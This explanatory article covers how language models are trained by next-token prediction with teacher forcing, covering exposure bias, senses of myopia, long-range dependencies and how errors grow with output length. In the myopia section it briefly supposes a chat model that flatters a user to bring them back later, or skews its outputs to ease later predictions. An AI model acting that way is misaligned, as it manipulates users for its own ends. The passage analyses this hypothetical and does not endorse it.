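# Next-token prediction with teacher forcing: when one-step training makes language models short-sighted

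## How a language model is trained one token at a time

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train the network on very large collections of text, adjusting its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) until it gives high probability to the pieces that actually came next. To generate text, a program runs the trained network, picks a next piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents produce their output this way.

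During training, the model always continues text that somebody else wrote, even when it predicted the previous token badly, but in use it soon has to continue its own output. Each training target is also only one token ahead, while users want a whole proof or program. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a growing belief that such a model is "merely an impressive improv artist" that writes fluently from word to word but doesn't plan. The usual reply is that one-step training loses nothing, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The arithmetic is correct, but how well it answers the criticism depends on how training works in practice and on what "short-sighted" means.

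### From probabilities to a loss

A token is a word or part of a word, and it is the unit that a language model reads and writes. Most English tokens are roughly whole words. Words in other languages are often split into more tokens. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A token's prefix is everything before it.

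The probability of a text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\,P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)\cdots P(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence of random events. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to split up the probability of a text; one could also start from the last token and work back. Left to right has the practical advantage that a model that predicts in that order can also write in that order.

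Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Take the sentence "The dog barked twice", and suppose that each word is one token. A small model might do as follows.

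| Prefix | Correct token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | The | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The | dog | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| The dog | barked | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| The dog barked | twice | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Losses computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. The four unrounded losses add up to 4.61 nats. The four probabilities multiply to 0.01, the probability of the whole sentence, and the negative natural logarithm of 0.01 is also 4.61, because a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The one-step losses therefore add up to an objective for the whole sequence. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) starts with the parameters that make whole training texts as probable as possible, and reaches the same objective by expanding that goal into a sum over tokens.

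One consequence is easy to miss. The sum does not favour near tokens over distant ones. Suppose that a change to the parameters raises the loss on "dog" from 1.39 to 1.50 and lowers the loss on "twice" from 2.30 to 1.90. The total falls by 0.29, so the change counts as an improvement even though the earlier prediction got worse. (Many developers divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives 1.15 nats per token here. The trade-off stays the same.)

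### Teacher forcing

All four prefixes in the example come from the sentence. If the model had given "cat" most of the probability after "The", its loss on "dog" would have been high, but the next prefix would still have been "The dog". Teacher forcing means giving the model the correct prefix at every training step, regardless of what it would have written. Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950. One player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece, and after each wrong guess the other player gives the right answer before the game continues.

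The name "teacher forcing" comes from work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived an exact way to train such networks while they ran, but it required a lot of computation. They reported that teacher forcing radically cut training time. Pearlmutter (1990), in *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes the method as "jamming the desired output values into units as the network runs", after the trainer has measured the error in the network's own output. Pearlmutter also notes that others had trouble with it in networks with more hidden units (units that are neither input nor output).

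The reason teacher forcing saves computation is easiest to see in some networks that Michael Jordan had built a few years earlier. Their only loop ran from the outputs back to the inputs. When the correct values replace the outputs in that loop, it no longer carries anything the network computed. Each step becomes a separate problem, and ordinary backpropagation (the standard method for working out how each parameter affects the loss) needs to cover only that step.

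Pearlmutter also noted that such a network can carry forward only the information contained in its correct outputs. It cannot learn to trace a figure eight, because at the crossing point the current position does not determine which loop comes next. Feeding in several past outputs instead of one helps somewhat, and a modern language model extends this about as far as possible by reading the entire prefix.

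Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text, and its attention layers update each vector with a weighted average of vectors across the text. A function called the softmax turns scores into these weights, which are never negative and sum to 1. Without a restriction, the position that holds "dog" could draw on the position that holds "barked", and the model could copy the word it is supposed to predict. The 2017 design prevents this with a causal mask, which sets every score for a later position to minus infinity. The softmax turns those scores into weights of zero, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

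With the mask in place, the network predicts every token of the text in a single pass. The input is the sentence shifted by one place, a start marker followed by "The dog barked", and the output is all four probability distributions. The network can compute them in parallel because the whole correct text is available from the beginning. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a study of a rival kind of model, attributes this scheme's dominance partly to its simplicity and ease of scaling.

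The saving grows with sequence length. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning the model on sequences of 64,000 tokens. The model can score every token in such a sequence in one pass, but generating the sequence would take 64,000 passes, each of which depends on the result of the previous one.

Methods that depart from teacher forcing lose much of this advantage. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) compares teacher forcing with latent reasoning, in which a model takes its own internal vectors as input instead of words. Generating *n* of these vectors takes *n* + 1 passes in a row, and training through them requires keeping every intermediate result in memory.

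### Generating text

Autoregressive generation produces text by sampling a token, adding it to the prefix and repeating. With the small model of the example it might go like this:

1. The prefix is only the start marker. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, and the program, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, picks it.
2. The prefix is "The". The model gives 0.25 to "dog" and, say, 0.2 to "cat". The draw falls on "cat".
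3. The prefix is now "The cat". The 0.8 for "barked" belonged to the prefix "The dog" and no longer applies. A new pass through the network puts most of the probability on "purred", and the program draws that.
4. The prefix is "The cat purred". The program draws "softly", and after that a special end marker, which stops the loop.

In training, the model would have incurred a loss for giving "dog" a low probability at the second step, then continued from "The dog" regardless. In generation, "cat" stays in the prefix for every later prediction.

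The chance that four draws in a row reproduce "The dog barked twice" is 0.01, the same probability used to compute the training loss. Other draws can also produce good sentences, such as "The cat purred softly". Problems start when a draw produces a token that would rarely appear in that position in real text. After "The dog the", for example, the model must continue a prefix unlike those in its training data. Any resulting harm is called exposure bias.

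### Which stages of training use it

Developers use teacher forcing in the early stages of building a model and move away from it later. Jurafsky and Martin divide training into four stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the tokens of an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, which they also call instruction tuning, it trains on instructions paired with good responses. Only the response tokens count towards the loss, and the model predicts each one from the instruction and the correct response tokens before it. *LoopVL* (2026), a report on a model that handles images and text, names teacher forcing as the method for this stage.

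In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own response, so the prefixes come from the model. A procedure scores the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent case, in which computer programs check each answer for correctness. Mellum2's developers ran this stage twice, once for a version that follows instructions directly and once for a version that reasons at length first.

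Preference alignment comes between supervised fine-tuning and this kind of reinforcement learning, and does not fit clearly into either category. The model learns from pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that developers can do this with reinforcement learning or without it, for instance with DPO (direct preference optimisation). Like teacher forcing, DPO computes the probability of each token in a fixed response given the response's earlier tokens, but its loss compares the two whole responses.

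Teacher-forced stages can use far more data than reinforcement learning. *LoopVL* used 16.81 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning and 6 million for reinforcement learning. These dataset figures probably leave out text that the model generated itself, so they overstate the gap somewhat. Trinity Large also had only a short stage of reinforcement learning, because its developers had used most of their computing time on pretraining. The proportions vary considerably between models. Testing a released model measures the combined effect of all its training stages, so isolating the effect of next-token prediction requires a version from before reinforcement learning.

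### The chain-rule defence

The reply to the critics, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the chain-rule defence, can now be stated exactly. If a next-token predictor gives every token its true probability after every prefix, then by the chain rule, sampling from it one token at a time produces each text with its true probability. This holds for any distribution over texts, however much foresight their writers needed. One example is the distribution defined by all the text now available on Earth, which *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, describes.

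This holds even when an early token depends on a later one. Suppose a tiny language contains two texts, "an owl" with probability 0.3 and "a rabbit" with probability 0.7, so the article depends on the noun that follows. A perfect predictor gives "an" 0.3 and "a" 0.7 at the first step, then gives the matching noun a probability of 1, and so reproduces the language. It doesn't have to choose the noun before the article. But its first-step probabilities are right only because they already account for which nouns may follow, and working that out could be very hard in a richer language.

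This predictor also has the lowest average loss, because the true probabilities minimize the average loss at every prefix. In the owl language, a model that gives the true probabilities has an average first-step loss of 0.61 nats, while a model that overrates "a" at 0.9 has an average of 0.76.

So a perfect next-token predictor exists for any distribution, and it has the lowest possible loss. Real models fall short of it, and the defence does not establish how much that matters. The loss is an average over prefixes that occur in the data. Unlike a perfect model, an imperfect one sometimes writes a token that the true distribution rules out. Its output is then a prefix that does not occur in the data, and the loss does not measure how the model will continue from there. Two models with the same loss could therefore behave quite differently over a long output.

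Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that errors during generation do not prove that the model failed to learn. If its one-step predictions are accurate on correct prefixes, a program that checks the output and backtracks after a mistake might still get a good plan from it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan see a deeper gap in the defence, which is that it doesn't show whether training finds a good predictor at all. Teacher forcing gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer as it learns to predict each later one. In some tasks, a model can fit the later tokens from the earlier ones by a trivial rule, and it then gets too little help in learning to choose the first token. Such a model predicts badly even on the kind of problem it trained on, and checking its output afterwards can't recover a plan it never learned. Bachmann and Nagarajan produced this failure in a small path-finding task. Whether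 it also occurs in large models trained on ordinary text is an empirical question that the chain rule can't settle.

### Four senses of short-sightedness

People in this debate often use the word "myopia", but not always in the same sense. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, janus (2023) distinguishes three meanings: whether a model considers the future at all, whether it gives weight to the accuracy of later predictions, and whether it takes account of the consequences of its own output. Grouping the meanings by where the evidence for each would be found gives four senses, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

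A model's supervision is myopic if each training target is one token ahead. In the sentence "The dog barked twice", the target after "The dog" is "barked", and "twice" does not affect that term of the loss. Next-token prediction is myopic in this sense by definition, so no experiment is needed to show it.

A model is myopic in its computation if, at each position, it computes only what helps predict the next token. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", such a model would not retrieve the tower's location, because the next token is almost certainly "is" and the location does not help predict it. janus reports that interpretability research (the study of what networks compute internally) found that real models do retrieve such facts immediately. Training can favour this because, in a transformer, the losses on later tokens also shape the computation at earlier positions.

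A model with this kind of myopia can still look ahead. In a chess game, for example, it may have to work through the opponent's replies to a move, but it does so only to predict the current token.

A language model's behaviour is myopic when its output drifts from the subject or ignores what a later part will need. For example, a model might end the first line of a couplet on "month" and have no rhyme for the second. The text alone does not show whether the model never computed anything about the second line, or did so and then happened to sample a bad token.

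A model is myopic in aims if it has no preference about what happens later as a result of its output. A chat model of this kind would not flatter a user today in order to bring the user back tomorrow. janus argues that pretraining on human text pushes models in this direction, because the text already exists and no prediction can change it. In a comment under the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrates this with a toy model, and the same reasoning applies to the dog example. If "soundly" always follows "slept" in the training texts, while many different words follow "barked", a model could make its later predictions easier by writing "slept" more often. Teacher forcing does not reward this, because the next token is taken from the training text whatever the model predicts.

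This describes the training objective, and janus cautions that a myopic objective does not guarantee a myopic model. Reinforcement learning also changes the incentive, because the reward depends on what the model wrote earlier.

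## How much of the training loss depends on distant text

Training pushes a model to learn long-range structure to the extent that doing so lowers the loss. In ordinary text this reduction is small, but it is not zero at any length researchers have measured.

### One planned token in a thousand

Suppose a model has a mean loss of 2.0 nats per token on a 1,000-token document, and one of those tokens is the first move in the solution to a puzzle. Predicting that move requires working out the rest of the solution, which the model can't do, so it spreads its probability evenly over five possible moves. Its loss on that token is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If the model learned to plan the move, this loss would fall to about zero, and the mean loss on the document would fall by 0.0016 nats, or 0.08 percent.

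A developer who watches only the mean loss would hardly notice this improvement, which could also come from making each of the other tokens 0.16 percent more probable. But without the plan, the model picks a wrong first move four times out of five, and the rest of its solution may then be useless. The loss weights all tokens equally, so the first move gets no extra weight for determining whether the solution works. Under teacher forcing, the loss also leaves out the consequences of a wrong first move, because the model incurs 1.61 nats once and then continues from the correct move.

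The problem is quite general, as Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved. They compared a perfect predictor that knows the whole past with the best predictor that uses only the last *w* tokens. Let *I* be the mutual information between past and future, which is the number of nats by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. The average loss of the short-memory predictor is then higher by at most

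$$\frac{I}{w}$$

If past and future share 50 nats of information, limiting memory to the last *w* = 1,000 tokens raises the loss by at most 0.05 nats per token, however far apart the related tokens are. The increase is limited because forgetting partly corrects itself. When the model predicts a token poorly because it has lost some fact about the past, that token carries information about the fact and stays in memory for the next *w* steps.

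Sharan and colleagues concluded that average error is a poor metric where long-range structure matters, as in natural language. They suggested scoring models only at selected steps.

### How far back predictions reach

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement of how much nearby text a language model needs to predict the next token, in *Short-Context Dominance*. They took passages from news articles, stories, government reports and other documents, and kept the cases in which a model given the full text predicted the next token correctly and confidently, meaning that the top token's probability exceeded the runner-up's by at least 0.2. They then showed the model only the last 32 tokens and added earlier text step by step until it was again correct and confident.

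In most cases, very little of the preceding text was enough. In tests with LLaMA-3, the last 64 tokens were enough in 81 percent of cases from news articles and 78 percent of those from Wikipedia. For government reports, with 6,000 to 7,000 tokens of preceding text, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 percent of cases. Many of these cases needed only 32 tokens, the shortest stretch tried. The pattern also held in seven other languages, in computer code and in reasoning that a model had written out.

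These shares come from a sample that excludes every token the model could not predict well even with the full text. Tokens that require planning may well be among those excluded. The criterion is also lenient, since it requires only that the top choice be right. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole probability distribution to stay close to the full-text one, the shares fell to 45 percent for news, 32 percent for Wikipedia and 36 percent for government reports.

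Their data also give a rough idea of how many tokens depend strongly on distant text. In one test on government reports, they marked positions where the model gave the correct token a probability of at least 37 percent when it had the full preceding text, and where this probability was more than seven times what it was with only the last 32 tokens. Their reported detection rates imply that about 5 percent of positions qualified.

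Distant text can also help a little with tokens that nearby text already makes likely. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) measured the total effect by giving four models varying amounts of preceding text from books and scientific documents of up to about 131,000 tokens. Every doubling of the preceding text lowered the loss, with no sign of a plateau, but each reduction was about 17 to 23 percent smaller than the one before. After ten doublings, when the text is about a thousand times longer, one more doubling lowers the loss by only 7 to 15 percent as much as the first did.

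When Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the nearest one, the models got less information from it, so the reduction in loss did not come only from knowing the topic. Computer code and formal proofs followed a different curve. In code, each doubling of the context reduced the loss by about the same amount up to roughly a thousand characters, after which the reductions shrank.

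These figures measure how much earlier text a model needs to predict a token, not how far ahead it has to plan. A puzzle can be 30 tokens long and still require a long search before the first move. So the share of tokens that a model can predict from nearby text is not the same as the share that needs no planning.

### Does the imbalance bias models?

Vakilian and colleagues suspected that training on mostly local predictions makes models favour words that fit the last few sentences over words that fit the whole text. They tested this with a correction called TaBoo (for "targeted boosting"), which changes the probabilities during generation and leaves the model itself alone. At each token it works as follows:

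1. The program computes the next-token probabilities twice, from the full text and from the last 32 tokens.
2. If the two distributions are close, it samples from the full-text one as usual.
3. If they differ, it finds the tokens whose probability is more than 0.05 higher with the full text. It multiplies their probabilities by a fixed factor, rescales everything to sum to 1 and samples.

They tested this on questions about long texts, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. TaBoo raised the average F1 over five sampled answers in all eleven combinations of model and dataset, by 1.2 to 9.6 points. For example, LLaMA-3-8B's score on questions about stories rose from 24.0 to 32.0.

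This is weaker evidence of a bias than it seems, because boosting tokens that are already fairly probable also makes sampling less random, which can raise the average quality of answers even if the model was not biased. If the model had been underusing distant text, its best answer out of five should have improved too, but the best answer's F1 fell in four of the eleven combinations. The experiment does show that the models had already extracted useful information from distant text, because TaBoo uses only their own probabilities.

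### A proof that the loss rewards long-range structure

A theoretical result points the other way. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025), the authors prove that a model with a low enough next-token loss must also get longer stretches right. They define this with tests. A test takes a prefix and the *k* tokens after it, and either passes or fails them. It might check whether a calculation is correct, or whether a bracket that opened earlier closes again. To apply it, take a real document of *n* tokens, let the model continue from each position in turn, and compare its continuations with the real ones. The test's advantage is the difference in failure rates, averaged over positions and documents:

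$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\Pr[\text{model's next } k \text{ tokens fail at } i] - \Pr[\text{real next } k \text{ tokens fail at } i]\Big)$$

An advantage of zero means that the test can't tell the model's text from real text. The theorem concerns recurrent networks. For any window *k*, tolerance *ε* and test size *ℓ*, minimizing the next-token loss over networks of a suitable size gives a model for which

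$$|a| \le \varepsilon$$

for every test that a recurrent network with at most *ℓ* nodes can carry out within a set running time. The model needs a number of nodes on the order of

$$\frac{k^2(k+\ell)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

which does not depend on the length of the document.

The idea of the proof is that anyone who had a successful test could use it to lower the loss:

1. Suppose that a test has advantage *α* against the model. Split the text into blocks of *k* tokens. In each block, multiply the probability of every continuation that fails the test by $e^{-\alpha}$, then rescale. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the mean loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$.
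2. A slightly larger network can carry out this correction. So if some test has an advantage above *ε* against the best network of one size, the best network of the next size has a loss lower by more than $\varepsilon^2/4k$.
3. The loss can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of steps in size can bring such a drop. If a step brings a smaller one, no successful test exists against the smaller of the two networks.

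Nobody has to know what the tests are. If the size is picked at random from a suitable range, training two networks is enough at least 90 percent of the time.

The most demanding assumption is that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss at each size, measured on the true distribution of texts and not on a finite sample. Developers use gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step but isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum. The networks are also enormous. With *k* = 100 and *ε* = 0.1, the constants in the proof give more than a trillion nodes, even for a language with only two different tokens.

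The running time grows exponentially with *k*, because the corrected network goes through every possible continuation of *k* tokens. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts. Their example is a text that gives a large number and then its prime factors. A person can easily write such a text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, and a small test can check the result. But a model continuing from the number must factor it, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that.

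The guarantee also covers only *k* tokens after a real prefix, not what happens after the model has written a long passage of its own, which the error bounds from imitation learning address. The advantage is an average over positions, so rare failures have little effect on it, much as with the loss. In the puzzle document, a test with a 100-token window includes the planned move when it starts from 100 of the 1,000 positions. The model gets the move wrong 80 percent of the time, so the test's advantage is only 0.08. A model that never learned to plan the move could therefore satisfy the theorem with *ε* = 0.1.

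Cao and Vempala also give a simpler bound that holds for any kind of model, including transformers. If a model's mean loss is *δ* nats above the lowest possible value, no test on *k* tokens has an advantage greater than

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\delta}{2}}$$

To guarantee an advantage of at most 0.1 over 100 tokens, the loss has to be within 0.0002 nats of the minimum, which is an eighth of the planned token's contribution to the mean. Since nobody knows the minimum for natural language, a developer can't check whether a model is this close.

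### Whether training gets far enough

The proof and the measurements are compatible. Distant text accounts for a small part of the loss, but a model must learn to use it to reach the lowest possible loss. In practice, the model will learn this only if training continues long enough and works well enough.

Language models seem to learn long-range structure late in training. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and measured its loss at intervals (*Large language models and the entropy of English*, 2025). The loss soon came close to its final value when the model had only a little preceding text, but improved much more slowly when it had a lot.

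The mean loss is a poor guide to when a model will learn a particular ability. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped within a fairly short period of training and levelled off again. The mean fell smoothly because different tokens dropped at different times, and some never dropped during the run. So if a model still guesses the first move of the puzzle, the mean loss curve doesn't show whether it will learn the move soon or never.

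Longer training on long documents does help. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, scored models only on tokens that clearly depend on distant text, much as Sharan and colleagues had proposed. These were tokens on which a reference model's loss was more than 2 nats lower with the full text than with a local chunk of 4,000 tokens. In 109 training runs, the loss on these tokens kept falling as the models trained on more long documents, and a simple formula predicted how fast.

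In a separate, longer run, the largest of these models (1.22 billion parameters) was still improving on long-text tasks after about 100 billion tokens of this training. Gains from the extra training remained after supervised fine-tuning. The formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually predict a loss below zero, but these models showed no clear sign of levelling off.

The loss on these selected tokens is a much better guide to long-range learning than the mean over all tokens, but it measures only the model's use of earlier text. Lookahead tasks require the model to work out a later token before it can choose an earlier one. Teacher-forced models fail some of these tasks even with ample data, so more training of the same kind is not always enough.

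## Estimating how errors grow with the length of the output

A model that predicts the next token well on real text may still go wrong somewhere in a long output of its own. The best-known argument about this comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who presented it in talks in 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability *ε* of being wrong. An output of *n* tokens is then entirely correct with probability

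$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

At an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 200-token output contains an error with probability 0.87. Half of all outputs are correct at a length of 69 tokens, or 693 tokens if the error rate is 0.1 percent. LeCun saw this decline in accuracy with length as a fundamental limit of autoregressive models.

The probability that an output is entirely correct falls exponentially with its length, but the error rate needed to keep that probability fixed falls only in inverse proportion to length. For a small per-token error rate *ε*, half the outputs are correct at a length of about 0.69/*ε*, so an output ten times as long needs an error rate ten times as low. For half of all 100,000-token outputs to be correct, the model can make about one error in 144,000 tokens.

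### What the formula assumes

The formula needs a definition of a wrong token, and a departure from one particular text won't do. If "dog" follows "The" in a quarter of real sentences, a perfect model writes something else three times out of four without making any mistake. A better definition is that a token is wrong if it rules out every acceptable output that was still possible before it. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability of such a token at position *i*, given that no earlier token was wrong. Then

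$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)\cdots(1-\varepsilon_n)$$

holds exactly, even if errors depend on each other. What remains open is how $\varepsilon_i$ changes along the output, and next-token accuracy does not measure that.

LeCun's version assumes that every token has the same error rate. In practice, most tokens are easy, and a few decide whether the output succeeds. Suppose an output contains ten decisions, each with a 5 percent chance of error, and the other tokens never go wrong. The output then has a 60 percent chance of being correct, whether it has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. Someone who measured the average error rate per token on the 1,000-token outputs (0.05 percent) and put it into the formula would predict only a 0.7 percent chance for the 10,000-token outputs. The number of decisions therefore matters more than the number of tokens, although longer outputs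 often contain more decisions.

Errors also cluster in particular tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would succeed on only 1.6 percent of tasks.

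When errors cluster on some prompts, long outputs are more reliable than the average error rate suggests. Suppose that half of all prompts are easy, with an error rate of 0.01 percent per token, and half are hard, with 1.99 percent. The average is 1 percent, but half of all 200-token outputs are correct, compared with 13 percent if every prompt had the average rate. At 1,000 tokens, 45 percent are still correct, compared with 0.004 percent. Nearly all of these correct outputs answer easy prompts, so their error rate on later tokens is only about 0.01 percent per token.

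The error rate could also rise as an output gets longer, because the model's own errors accumulate in the prefix. Experiments on self-conditioning test for this.

### What recovery changes

The formula also assumes that errors can't be corrected. This fits chess, where players can't take back a move. But a model that reasons in writing can correct an earlier mistake, and a coding agent can run its program and fix what fails.

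In a simple model of recovery, an output is either on track or in error at each step. While it is on track, an error begins with probability *a* = 0.01. While it is in error, the model repairs it with probability *b* = 0.2. The probability of being in error after *t* steps is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\Big(1-(1-a-b)^t\Big)$$

The error rate reaches 4.3 percent by the tenth step and then levels off at 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8 percent. Any longer output therefore has about 4.8 percent of its steps in error.

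With recovery, a 200-step output is on track at the end 95 percent of the time, which is enough for a user who wants a working program and doesn't mind the false starts. The share of outputs with no errors at all is still only 13 percent.

The benefit depends heavily on how likely the model is to repair an error. If it repairs an error with probability 0.02 per step instead of 0.2, a third of all steps are in error. If the model can never repair some errors, the exponential decline returns, but at a lower rate. The table gives the probability that the output is correct at its final step under each set of assumptions.

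| Assumptions | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every error is final, 1 percent per step | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
| Every error is final, half the prompts easy and half hard | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The model repairs errors with probability 0.2 per step | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same, but one error in 20 is beyond repair | 0.87 | 0.59 |

To predict how reliable a model will be on long outputs, a developer needs to know how often it makes errors that it can't undo, and the overall error rate is a poor substitute for this.

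### The quadratic bound

Researchers met the same problem earlier with robots and self-driving cars. Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert from records of the expert's actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. A car trained this way may drift towards the edge of the road, where it has no examples to follow because the expert never went there. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token.

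In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the damage, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate. Suppose that a task has *H* steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and that the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability *ε* in situations the expert reaches. The argument goes as follows:

1. The probability that the learner's first mistake comes at a given step is at most its error rate at that step.
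2. After a first mistake, the learner may be in situations it never saw in training. In the worst case it earns nothing from then on, which costs at most *H* points.
3. The error rates over all *H* steps add up to *εH*, so the expected loss is at most *εH*².

If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst-case loss is about half the error rate times the square of the number of steps. At an error rate of 0.01 percent, that is 0.5 points out of 100 on a 100-step task and 50 out of 1,000 on a 1,000-step task. A learner that lost only one point per mistake would lose 0.1 points on the longer task. Foster and colleagues note that quadratic growth can occur even in a task with only three possible situations.

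Errors grow linearly with the length of the output if a single mistake lowers the score by only a few points and the learner can recover from it. A learner can't learn to recover from records of an expert who makes no mistakes, so algorithms such as DAgger have the expert label situations that the learner itself reached.

### Guarantees that do not depend on length

Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound when it uses the log loss, which is another name for the cross-entropy loss of language models. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the learner's expected shortfall is at most on the order of

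$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where *R* is the range of the total score, |Π| is the number of candidate models and *n* is the number of recorded sequences. The length *H* does not appear.

The reason is easiest to see for candidates that, like the expert, always make the same choice in the same context. A single departure from the expert rules out such a candidate, because it gave the expert's actual choice a probability of zero and so has an infinite loss. Suppose a candidate would depart from the expert somewhere in 5 percent of sequences. The chance that 100 recorded sequences include no departure is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent. This chance doesn't depend on the length of the sequences, because a longer sequence has more places where the candidate could depart from the expert, and training checks all of them.

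Writers do vary their choices, so for text the guarantee takes another form. It uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For each possible text, take the square root of its probability under each distribution, subtract one root from the other and square the result. Adding this up over all texts gives the squared distance:

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2$$

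It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no text in common. It is useful because it limits the difference in quality. For any way of scoring texts from 0 to 1, such as for correctness or coherence, the average scores under the two distributions differ by at most *D*. A squared distance of 0.0001 therefore means a gap of at most one percentage point.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, training on the log loss gives a model whose squared distance from the true distribution is at most

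$$\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate models, 100,000 training texts and *δ* = 0.05, this is 0.00034, so the average score is at most 0.018 below that of real text. The bound is the same for texts of 100 tokens and texts of 100,000. (A real network has infinitely many possible settings. The guarantee then uses a measure of how varied they are, so these figures only illustrate how the bound behaves.)

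The guarantee requires that the candidates include the true distribution and that training find the candidate with the lowest loss, which Cao and Vempala's proof also assumed. The total score must also stay within a fixed range, as it does when a generated proof is marked only right or wrong. If each step earns its own point, the range and the possible shortfall both grow in proportion to the length. The number of training sequences needed to keep the shortfall below a given number of points then grows linearly with the length if the expert never varies, and quadratically in the worst case otherwise.

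The candidates must also share their parameters across positions, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each position, log |Π| would grow in proportion to *H*.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training models to imitate an expert on tasks of varying length. For a simulated walking robot, the performance gap between the models and the expert did not depend on task length, and for the Atari game BeamRider it shrank slightly on longer tasks. In simplified experiments with transformers that generated text, performance also largely did not depend on length, though the results were less clear.

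### When no setting of the parameters is exactly right

Real language models are almost certainly misspecified, which breaks the first condition. No setting of a misspecified model's parameters represents the true distribution of the data exactly. Examples include a model of limited size that learns from all the text on the internet and a small model that learns to copy a larger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that the error can then grow with the output length *H* again. The best available model can have a squared Hellinger distance of *ε*² from the true distribution while next-token training picks one whose squared distance is on the order of *ε*²*H*, up to a constant limit.

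In a small example of how this can happen, every text has 1,000 tokens, each either 0 or 1. One text in a thousand follows a special mark and contains only 1s. In the other texts, every token is a fair coin toss. Training selects one of two models. Model A gives 1 a probability of 0.5 in every text. Model B predicts the marked texts perfectly but gives 1 a probability of 0.51 in the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
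|---|---|---|
| Average loss above the minimum, nats per text | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the truth | 0.002 | 0.098 |

Model A is wrong about only one text in a thousand, but on that text it incurs 0.69 nats of excess loss at each of 1,000 tokens. This outweighs model B's small error on all the other texts, so next-token training picks model B, even though its squared Hellinger distance is 49 times as large as model A's. With 100-token texts, training still picks model B, but the ratio is 5. The loss on a badly predicted text grows with its length, while the text's contribution to the Hellinger distance has a fixed limit.

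The score gap depends on *D*, not *D*², so it grows with the square root of the length. If the best model's scores are within 0.01 of real text, a next-token predictor's scores could be off by about 0.1 at 100 tokens and 0.3 at 1,000, ignoring constants. This is a worst case, and nothing shows that language models reach it.

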